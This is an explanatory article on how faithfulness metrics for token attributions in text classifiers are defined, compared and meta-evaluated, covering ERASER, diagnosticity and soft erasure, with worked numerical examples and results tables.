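# Comparing and testing faithfulness metrics for text classifier attributions

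## Token attributions and the metrics that score them

A text classifier is a computer model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, for instance film reviews into positive and negative. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. It then outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. Most current classifiers are large neural networks, and nobody can tell from their parameters why one review was classified as positive and another as negative.

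A token attribution is a list of scores, one per token, for how much each token contributed to the prediction. Software usually displays the list as a heat map, with high-scoring words in a darker colour. Many procedures produce such lists, often with conflicting scores for the same prediction, so researchers compare them with faithfulness metrics. A faithfulness metric is a formula that takes an attribution, a model and an input and returns a number meant to show how well the attribution reflects what the model did. The metrics also give conflicting results, so a smaller body of research, called meta-evaluation, tests the metrics themselves.

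### How attribution methods work

Several methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the predicted class's probability changes when a token's embedding moves slightly. The gradient has one number for each dimension of the embedding, and the gradient norm combines these into a single score, the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm discards the sign, so the score no longer shows whether a change would raise or lower the output, as Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) noted for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*.

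Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, element by element, and adds up the products. The idea comes from linear models, where a coefficient times a feature's value is exactly that feature's contribution. Neural networks are not linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example of how the method can fail. The example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

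Their remedy was Integrated Gradients. The method picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of information (for text, an embedding of all zeros), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and collects the gradients along the way. For dimension i of an input x with baseline x′, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, that gives a score of 1, the right answer. In general the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. A token's score still has to combine the scores of its embedding's dimensions, and here practice varies. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution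 on Text Classification* (2019) sums them, while Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, took either their mean or their norm. Two papers that both report results for "Integrated Gradients" may not have computed the same thing.

Other methods need no access to the model's internals. Leave-one-out, also called word omission, deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability falls. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a variant that measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some of the scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One such word was "skip" in a positive review that urged readers to skip work and see the film.

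LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes many words at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate copies of the text with random words missing, record the classifier's output for each copy, and fit a linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. Each word's score is its weight in the linear model. They tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. Discoveries like this make attributions attractive, but they are useful only if the scores are right.

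Many models already compute attention weights. An attention layer forms a weighted average of the representations of all tokens, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself is important, because the representation at its position has usually already absorbed information from the words around it. The weight therefore applies to the word in its context, as Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) point out in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, checking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer itself, and still found them to be noisy predictors.

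### Faithfulness and plausibility

A faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, while a plausible one is convincing to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers had been confusing the two. Suppose a review classifier has learned that one director's films always get good reviews, and it relies on the director's name to predict that a review is positive. A faithful attribution would give the name the highest score, even though that looks odd to a reader. Highlighting "charming" instead would look sensible but misrepresent how the classifier made its prediction.

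Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these heat maps because highlighted punctuation signals an error, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the prediction. A study that measured only how well people performed with the explanations would rate the system highly. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as criminal justice, where a judge might mistake a convincing explanation of a risk score for the real one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem.

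Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules for evaluation from this. People should not grade faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. The evaluation also should not depend on the correct labels, because an explanation should identify the causes of wrong predictions too. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

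Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use a slightly different definition, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. "Behaviour" fits the common metrics better than "reasoning" because these metrics use only the model's outputs.

### The six metrics

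Nearly all faithfulness metrics for text rely on erasure, in which the evaluator deletes, masks or replaces tokens and records how the model's output changes. If an attribution correctly identifies the tokens that matter, erasing its top-scored tokens should change the output substantially. Critics have challenged that inference, mainly because the altered text may be unlike the model's training data.

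The table gives the six metrics that Chan and colleagues compared. In it, p is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the full text, even when the input is an altered text. The symbol ρ is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Metric | Calculation | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | p(full text) − p(text without the top tokens) | Higher |
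| Sufficiency | p(full text) − p(top tokens alone) | Lower |
| Decision flip, most important token | 1 if removing the top token changes the predicted class, otherwise 0 | Higher |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Smallest number of top tokens whose removal changes the predicted class, divided by the length of the text; 1 if the class never changes | Lower |
| Correlation between importance and output probability | −ρ between each token's score and p(text without that token) | Higher |
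| Monotonicity | ρ between each token's score and p just after that token is added, starting from an empty text and adding the least important tokens first | Higher |

An invented example illustrates the first two metrics. A model gives "a dull but charming film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability drops to 0.30 without "charming" and to 0.88 without "film". It is 0.95 when "charming" is the only word and 0.55 when "film" is the only word.

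One attribution ranks "charming" first and another ranks "film" first. If we count only the top word, the "charming" attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. The "film" attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The "charming" attribution does better on both metrics. Its sufficiency is negative because the model gives "charming" alone a higher positive score than the whole sentence, where "dull" lowers the score.

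The names are confusing because a low sufficiency score means that the top tokens are sufficient. Published papers also mix up the metrics, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. For example, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency in its text as the effect of removing the top tokens, which is comprehensiveness, but its formula for sufficiency is the standard one.

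The decision-flip metrics measure only whether the predicted class changes, not how much its probability changes. In the example, removing "charming" takes the probability of "positive" below one half, so the prediction flips. The attribution that puts "charming" first scores 1 on the most-important-token test and 1/5 on the fraction test. Removing "film" does not flip the prediction, so the other attribution scores 0 on the first test and at least 2/5 on the second. Flips were less common on real texts in the unmodified models that Chrysostomou and Aletras trained, where deleting the word with the highest attention weight flipped only 5.4% or 8.4% of predictions on average, depending on the type of attention. The attributions may have been poor, but long reviews also tend to contain several words that support the same class, in which case no single deletion can flip the prediction, however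 good the attribution is.

The fraction test has changed since it first appeared. Serrano and Smith erased entries in the attention layer and left out every input whose prediction never flipped. Chrysostomou and Aletras erased words in the text instead. Chan and colleagues kept the inputs that never flip and gave them the worst possible score of 1. That scoring choice matters when a model is biased towards one class, because a text is hard to flip under any ranking if the model predicts the same class for an empty input.

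The last two metrics in the table come from a software toolkit that *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes. They use the whole list of scores, while the others use only the top of the ranking. For the correlation metric, the toolkit replaces the most important feature with a neutral value, records the probability, restores the feature and moves on to the next. The formula has a minus sign because higher scores should go with lower probabilities. Monotonicity starts with an empty text. The toolkit's version adds the features with positive scores, from least to most important, and checks that the probability keeps rising; Chan and colleagues turned this check into a correlation. In the example, an attribution that ranks "charming" first adds that word last, and the final step raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90. If the attribution ranks "film" first instead, the final step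 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.90.

Some of these metrics closely resemble the methods they score. Leave-one-out attribution scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is deleted, and the correlation metric compares a method's scores with the probabilities after the same deletions. If both delete words in the same way and the scores are not all equal, leave-one-out necessarily gets a perfect 1. Its top-scoring word also always gives the highest comprehensiveness of any single word. High results on these metrics are therefore weak evidence that leave-one-out is faithful in any wider sense.

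### ERASER and the averaging of scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave comprehensiveness and sufficiency their present form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English-language datasets. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and answering questions about a passage. In each dataset, people have marked the pieces of text, called rationales, that justify the correct answer. The benchmark can therefore measure plausibility, as agreement with the human marks, as well as faithfulness.

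Both faithfulness metrics depend on how many tokens count as "top". One option in ERASER is to take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to compute the metric for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a name they took from image research.

In the original version Samek and colleagues ranked small patches of an image by importance and replaced them one after another with random pixels, the most relevant first. They then averaged the fall in the classifier's score:

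AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed from k = 0 to L,

where f is the classifier's score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements. A further average over all images gives the final figure. On a graph of the score against the number of replaced patches, a good ranking makes the curve drop steeply and leaves a large area above it.

Suppose that erasing the five fractions of a long review lowers the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. These drops sum to 1.55. ERASER's formula, like the image version, counts the intact text as an extra step, so it divides by six and gives 0.26. Chan and colleagues divide by five and get 0.31. For comprehensiveness, the extra step adds nothing to the sum, so both conventions rank attributions the same way, but their scores are not comparable. The average also rests on fewer distinct deletions in a short text than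 in a long one, because the two smallest fractions of a twenty-word sentence come to one word at most.

In ERASER's results on film reviews, the most plausible attributions were not the most faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores on the same model. Attention weights agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.417 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. It was also slightly ahead of attention on sufficiency, where lower is better, at 0.093 against 0.097.

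Random scores were included as a baseline because the metrics depend on the model and the data as well as on the attribution. Random rankings had a sufficiency of 0.330 on the film reviews but 0.122 on FEVER, the claim-checking dataset. Attention weights also scored 0.122 on FEVER, which is no better than chance, although it would look good next to the film-review results.

Erasure scores of this kind are still used routinely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC among the common ways to assess attributions for large language models. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduces an attribution method and supports it with tests on classifiers ranging from BERT, an early and widely used language model, to Llama-2. One test removes the most relevant tokens first and another removes the least relevant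 first, so the evidence for the method is only as reliable as the erasure metric used.

### Why the metrics need testing

One metric can rank an attribution best while another ranks it worst. Chan and colleagues show this with four attributions of a single model's prediction on a sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution is the best of the four and word omission's is the worst when they are scored by the fraction of tokens needed to flip the decision. The two swap places when scored by sufficiency.

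One response when metrics disagree is that they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and they argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves room for both. Highlighting a word may mean that the prediction depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. In a review that calls a film both "charming" and "delightful", either word might be enough and neither necessary. "Charming" would then correctly get a poor comprehensiveness score and a good sufficiency score. This argument is persuasive, but it does not explain every conflict. A metric can also fail to measure what it is meant to, for instance because the model handles the damaged text badly, and the score alone does not show whether a conflict comes from such a failure or from a real difference in what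 the metrics measure.

The most direct way to test the metrics would be to compare their scores with the true importance of the words. This is possible for a linear model, whose coefficients can be inspected. For a neural network, the true importance is usually unknown, and human annotators cannot supply it, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that no empirical test they could think of could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input, so they relied on mathematical axioms instead. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question in the paper that introduced the field's two most popular metrics. Researchers who want to test a metric therefore have to find or construct cases in which they can be fairly sure of the answer beforehand. The simplest such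 case compares a real attribution with a random one, which is the basis of a measure called diagnosticity.

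## Comparing metrics by diagnosticity and computing cost

Diagnosticity is the probability that a faithfulness metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two attributions. Chan and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to compare the six metrics in the table above, and they also measured how much computation each metric needs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best on the two criteria combined, so they recommended them. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) cite this result as evidence that both metrics are effective, and then try to improve them.

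### Definition and estimation

Take two attributions, u and v, of one model's prediction on one text, and write u ≻ v if u is more faithful than v. The diagnosticity of a metric F is

D(F) = P(F scores u better than v | u ≻ v).

A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and a metric that ranks the two attributions in a pair at random has 0.5. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs and know which attribution in each is more faithful. If the metric gives that attribution the better score in 880 pairs, its estimated diagnosticity is 0.88.

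In practice the right order is unknown, so Chan and colleagues settle for pairs in which u is very likely to be the more faithful one. They define ε-diagnosticity as

Dε(F) = P(F scores u better than v | P(u ≻ v) > 1 − ε),

where ε is a small number that stands for the remaining doubt.

To build each pair, they randomly pick a text from the test set and one of six procedures to produce u. The six are LIME, word omission, and two versions each of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, one that averages over the embedding's dimensions and one that takes the norm. For v, they give every token a random score between 0 and 1. They argue that u is very likely to be more faithful than v because all six procedures draw on the model's behaviour, while the random scores do not depend on it. The estimate is the share of pairs in which the metric gives u the better score.

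A short theorem connects this estimate to true diagnosticity: the two differ by less than ε. Suppose that u really is more faithful in a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs. The metric favours u in a share D of those pairs and in some unknown share q of the rest. Overall it favours u with probability

(1 − ε)D + εq = D + ε(q − D).

Both q and D lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't be larger than ε.

For example, suppose a fifth of the supposedly faithful attributions are no better than random. A metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.95 favours u in 95% of the sound pairs and half of the unsound pairs, so its measured diagnosticity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. ε is 0.1 because u is the worse attribution in half of the unsound pairs, or a tenth of all pairs. The error of 0.09 is just inside the bound.

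The theorem gives no value for ε, which Chan and colleagues call "presumably small" but do not measure. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that the metric's success rate on the correctly ordered test pairs equals D. But D covers every pair in which one attribution is more faithful, including pairs of two good attributions, while the test pairs always compare a method with random scores. If the metric ranks those pairs correctly more often than others, the estimate can exceed D by more than ε.

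### Results on three datasets

Chan and colleagues used three English datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens. IMDB contains whole film reviews, averaging about 193 tokens, and AG News contains news items in four topics, averaging about 48 tokens. On each dataset they trained BERT and a simpler convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes three words at a time. BERT was more accurate on all three datasets. The gap was largest on SST, where BERT's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.917 and the CNN's was 0.804. They built 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset, or 48,000 in all.

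The table shows diagnosticity in per cent.

| Metric | BERT: SST | BERT: IMDB | BERT: AG | BERT: average | CNN: SST | CNN: IMDB | CNN: AG | CNN: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
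| Correlation | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Decision flip, most important token | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

Comprehensiveness has the highest average for both models, but it scores highest in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Monotonicity scores highest in the other three. With 8,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The error is probably larger on SST, where each of the 1,821 test sentences was used in more than four pairs on average. For the CNN, the averages for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and monotonicity are nearly tied, within 0.7 points of each other. For BERT, comprehensiveness has a three-point lead, which is too large to be sampling error.

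Chan and colleagues attribute that lead to how BERT represents text. Its representation of each token depends on all the others, so removing a few important tokens alters the whole context and is likely to change the output sharply. This explanation seems incomplete, because removing random tokens also alters the context, and the sufficiency test removes at least as much text as the comprehensiveness test at every cut-off.

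Comprehensiveness, monotonicity and the fraction test all use the same curve, which shows how the probability changes as the top-scored tokens are removed one at a time. Comprehensiveness uses five points on the curve and monotonicity uses all of them, yet monotonicity has a slightly lower average diagnosticity with both models. The fraction test ignores the size of the drops, which may be why it does worse.

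### Ties

The most-important-token test scores far worse than guessing, largely because Chan and colleagues count ties as failures: a metric is right only if u gets a strictly better score than v. The test gives 0 when there is no flip, and they cite a flip rate of at most 14% for recent attribution methods, so most pairs end in a tie.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed the rule so that a tie earns half a point and random scoring always gives 0.5. Let a be the share of pairs in which only u's top token flips the prediction, and b the share in which only v's does. The strict rule gives the metric a score of a. The revised rule gives

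a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

With BERT, a is 0.081, so the revised score could be 0.54 at most. That describes more fairly a metric that gives no result for most texts, but it is a poor score, so the advice not to use the test still applies.

The fraction test can also produce ties, for instance when neither ranking ever flips the prediction. Its scores would rise under the revised rule, though the published figures don't show by how much. With BERT, it already scores slightly higher than the correlation metric. Ties may also have lowered the scores that Zhao and Aletras report. They used the strict rule with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that set negative differences to zero, and these averaged 0.394 and 0.349, both below chance.

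### Computing cost

Chan and colleagues measure how much computing a metric needs by counting forward passes, where one pass means running the model once on one text. These passes take up almost all of a metric's computing time. Speed matters to developers who score many attributions while they improve a method, and to anyone who wants to check each explanation in a running system before a user sees it.

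| Metric | Passes for a text of n tokens | SST | IMDB | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flip, most important token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 1 to n | 9.3 | 78.7 | 30.0 |
| Correlation | n | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 |
| Monotonicity | n | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each need five passes per text, one for each cut-off, however long the text is (texts of fewer than five tokens need fewer). This count excludes the pass on the unaltered text, which a user has normally run already. Correlation and monotonicity need one pass per token. To score one attribution method on all 25,000 IMDB test reviews, comprehensiveness takes 125,000 passes and monotonicity about 4.8 million. The gap in running time grows faster than the table suggests, because each pass also takes longer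 on a longer text. The number of passes the fraction test needs depends on how soon the prediction flips. On average, it deleted about 40% to 63% of the tokens, counting texts whose prediction never flipped.

These figures are for one attribution at a time, so they overstate the computation the correlation metric needs when researchers compare several methods. That metric deletes each token singly, and the resulting probabilities do not depend on the attribution, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every method. On SST, comparing five methods by comprehensiveness takes 25 passes per sentence, while the correlation metric takes about 20 for any number of methods. On IMDB, the two metrics would need the same number of passes at about 39 methods. Monotonicity gains much less from reuse because its deletions follow each attribution's ranking.

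Computing an attribution can also take more computation than scoring it. Word omission needs a pass for every token, and in the setup of *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. The metric proposed in that paper takes even more, because it repeatedly masks the top-scored tokens throughout a dataset, retrains the model and recomputes the attributions. The number of forward passes is therefore a poor measure of the computation it needs.

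Computing demands still limit what researchers test. In the experiments on long passages in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), comprehensiveness and sufficiency cover only the top 1% to 5% of tokens, partly to keep the number of passes through the model manageable. Zaman and Srivastava left one slow metric for written explanations out of their tests on larger models.

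Chan and colleagues put diagnosticity before speed. A metric that cannot distinguish faithful attributions from unfaithful ones is useless however fast it runs, and they reject the most-important-token test for that reason. Someone with little hardware or time might accept a somewhat less diagnostic metric if it is faster. The choice among these six is easy because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are about as diagnostic as monotonicity and much faster on long texts.

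### Attributions that do not beat random scores

The estimate depends on the six procedures nearly always producing more faithful attributions than a random number generator. This seems doubtful, even in theory, for the procedure that averages the gradient over the embedding's dimensions. That average shows how the output changes when all of a token's embedding values rise by the same small amount, and there is no obvious reason why this particular change should reflect the token's importance.

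Random attributions can also be good by luck. In "a dull but charming film", one in five puts "charming" first. This happens less often in longer texts, but long texts tend to repeat their important information. Zhao and Aletras looked at a medical abstract where repeated words, many of them uninformative, made up much of an attribution method's top 20%. They suggest that a random selection can be more informative in such cases because it is more varied.

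Experiments give further reason for doubt. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution method faithful only if masking its top tokens hurts a retrained model more than masking random ones. They found that faithfulness by this standard depends on both the model and the task. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention and gradient attributions with random token sets on seven language models and four English datasets. They kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and checked how often the remaining tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, the attribution did better than the random sets less than half of the time. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients, which often gave the top scores to words such as "a" at the start of the sentence.

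Basu and Chakraborty blame the attributions for these results and call them anti-faithful. But their win rate is essentially the diagnosticity of sufficiency at a single cut-off, calculated for one attribution method at a time. Chan and colleagues would read the same low number as a fault in the metric. The number alone doesn't show which reading is right. One of Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons shows how much the metric matters. On an inference dataset, the same Llama-3.2 attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% when the other words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced with words from other examples.

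The same ambiguity affects the main results of Chan and colleagues. Comprehensiveness scored 76.7% with BERT. An imperfect metric could get that score if all the attributions from the six procedures were good. A perfect metric could also get it if u were the worse attribution in 23% of the pairs, which would happen if nearly half of the procedures' attributions were no better than random. The scores are therefore hard to interpret as absolute measures of a metric's quality.

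The ranking of the metrics is more reliable than their scores. If the metrics have no bias for or against worthless attributions, those attributions pull every metric's score towards 50% in the same proportion, so the order stays the same. The order can change if a metric and an attribution method share a flaw.

### Metrics and methods that both use erasure

Two of the six procedures, word omission and LIME, work by deleting words, as do all six metrics. A metric may score attributions from these two procedures higher because it relies on the same deletions, even if those deletions are a poor guide to how the model handles the intact text.

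The correlation metric is the clearest case because, as explained earlier, it always gives word omission a perfect score. About one pair in six contains a word-omission attribution, and the metric is right on practically all of them whether or not word omission is faithful. Without these pairs, its average would fall from 66.9% to about 60% with BERT and from 71.0% to about 65% with the CNN.

The overlap is weaker for comprehensiveness. Word omission is guaranteed to make the best choice only when the cut-off amounts to a single token, because the effect of deleting several words together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

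This overlap can explain only part of comprehensiveness's advantage over guessing. Pairs that involve LIME or word omission make up a third of the total. Even if comprehensiveness were right on all of them, it would still have to be right on 65% of the gradient pairs with BERT and 63% with the CNN to reach its published averages. The gradient methods delete nothing, so comprehensiveness also detects something in attributions that aren't based on deletion. For the correlation metric with BERT, the same calculation gives 50% on the gradient pairs, which is no better than guessing, so the overlap could account for its whole advantage.

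The overlap would be greatest if researchers searched directly for the attributions that score best on a metric. Zhou (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, points out that this can be done for comprehensiveness or sufficiency. If Chan and colleagues had built their pairs from such attributions, the chosen metric would have scored close to 100% whether or not it measures faithfulness.

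### Ordering two good attributions

Researchers mostly use faithfulness metrics to choose between serious methods, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, which is much harder than telling either of them from random scores. Suppose a method's comprehensiveness is on average 0.20 higher than that of random scores, and the difference varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the method scores higher in 84% of the pairs. If two good methods differ by only 0.02 on average, with the same variation between texts, the better one scores higher in 54% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

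How much this matters depends on how the metric is used. Averaged over 1,000 texts, even a difference of 0.02 would put the better method ahead almost every time, so a noisy metric can still rank methods across a dataset. But averaging does not remove a systematic bias towards one method, and a metric with high diagnosticity can still have such a bias. Chan and colleagues also want to use metrics to spot individual unfaithful attributions, where there is nothing to average. With BERT, even the most diagnostic metric failed to score the method's attribution above random scores in 23% of pairs.

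*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes judging a single attribution by comparing it with its own reversal, in which the most important feature becomes the least important and so on. This takes less computation than scoring many random attributions, and a single random attribution gives only a rough idea of how good the alternatives are. On a small dataset with ten variables, comparison with the reversal kept 85% of pairs of attributions in the order given by the original metric. Matching that with random attributions required averaging over more than six of them. The method shows where an attribution stands among the alternatives according to the chosen metric, so any fault in that metric also affects the result.

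A metric could also pass the random test without using the model at all. For example, a metric for film reviews could count the adjectives among the top-scored words. Attribution methods that work even moderately well on sentiment classifiers probably pick out more adjectives than chance would, so this metric would do better than guessing. But it would give the same attribution the same score whichever model it came from. It measures something close to plausibility, and diagnosticity does not penalise this.

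The definition also assumes a single correct order, although comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree without either being wrong. Shanklin and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues and object that a metric can reliably measure a requirement that is wrong for the purpose. This hardly matters for comparisons with random scores, which should usually do badly in either sense, but it matters a good deal when comparing two serious methods, because "more faithful" may have no single meaning.

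Chan and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of the missing ground truth, and they suggest that future work test the metrics on a transparent model such as linear regression. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) ran a similar test on images in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They trained decision trees to predict a number from the simple shapes in a picture, treated the pixels a tree checked to make its prediction as the true explanation, and scored that explanation with four metrics. Even the best metric was 30% away from the value that a perfect explanation should get, and they concluded that none was reliable enough for real use.

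We can tell exactly which pixels a decision tree checks, but the weights that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave those pixels are open to dispute. They based the weights on how well each check separated the training examples, which need not match how much each pixel affects a particular prediction. Some of the 30% may therefore come from the supposedly perfect explanation rather than from the metrics. Decision trees on synthetic images also differ greatly from BERT on film reviews, so the result is a warning about erasure metrics in general and does not directly test the ranking that Chan and colleagues found.

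## Later tests that build on diagnosticity

Researchers soon used diagnosticity to argue for new metrics. Zhao and Aletras used it to support "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, still comparing explanations with random scores. Others replaced the random scores with explanations that they had made worse in a known way.

### Soft erasure

At any one cut-off, comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the top tokens alike, so two attributions with the same top two words get the same result, even if one gives those words equal scores and the other gives them very different scores. Zhao and Aletras wanted a metric that used the whole list of scores. They also wanted to avoid deleting entire words, because a model may behave oddly on text with words missing.

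Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness work on the individual numbers in each token's embedding. If a token has an attribution score a between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability a and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness does the same with probability 1 − a. If "charming" has a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 614 of them and the comprehensiveness test about 154. A token's embedding is certain to be kept or zeroed in full only if its score is exactly 0 or 1.

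The model then runs on the damaged embeddings. Let p be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, p₀ its probability when every embedding is zero, and p(keep) and p(remove) its probabilities in the two tests. If p is larger than p₀, the formulas simplify to

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p − p(remove)) / (p − p₀)

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p − p(keep)) / (p − p₀).

Dividing by p − p₀ expresses each drop as a share of the drop from erasing everything. Higher is better for both metrics, whereas lower is better for the original sufficiency. If p is 0.90, p₀ is 0.50, p(remove) is 0.60 and p(keep) is 0.80, then soft comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and soft sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75.

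### Soft and hard versions compared

Zhao and Aletras tested the soft metrics against the ordinary "hard" ones, which they normalised in the same way and averaged over the usual five cut-offs. They used BERT on SST and AG News, and two related models on longer texts. SciBERT predicted from abstracts of medical trials how a treatment compared with an alternative (the Evidence Inference dataset), and RoBERTa predicted whether an answer to a question about a passage was true (MultiRC). The attributions came from attention weights, attention weights scaled by their gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

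The table shows diagnosticity, averaged over the five methods.

| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, hard | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensiveness, soft | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency, hard | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Sufficiency, soft | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

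The soft versions have higher diagnosticity on average, but soft comprehensiveness scores lower than the hard version on MultiRC, and soft sufficiency scores lower on AG News. (The paper's text swaps the two datasets.) In the separate results for each dataset and attribution method, the soft version scores higher in 28 of 40 comparisons, with one tie.

The low scores of the hard metrics are puzzling. With BERT on SST and AG News, comprehensiveness scored 40.9% and 41.6%, compared with 75.4% and 74.2% in the study by Chan and colleagues. Normalisation can't explain the gap, because it divides both scores in a pair by the same number. The choice of attribution methods can explain only part of it, because in the earlier study comprehensiveness must have been right on at least 61% of the pairs that didn't involve LIME or word omission.

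Ties may also have lowered the scores, as explained earlier, but nearly half of the pairs would have to be ties to lower a score from 75% to 41%. That seems unlikely, because a tie normally requires that neither attribution's top tokens lower the probability at any of the five cut-offs. Whatever the reason, diagnosticity scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same metric, model and dataset.

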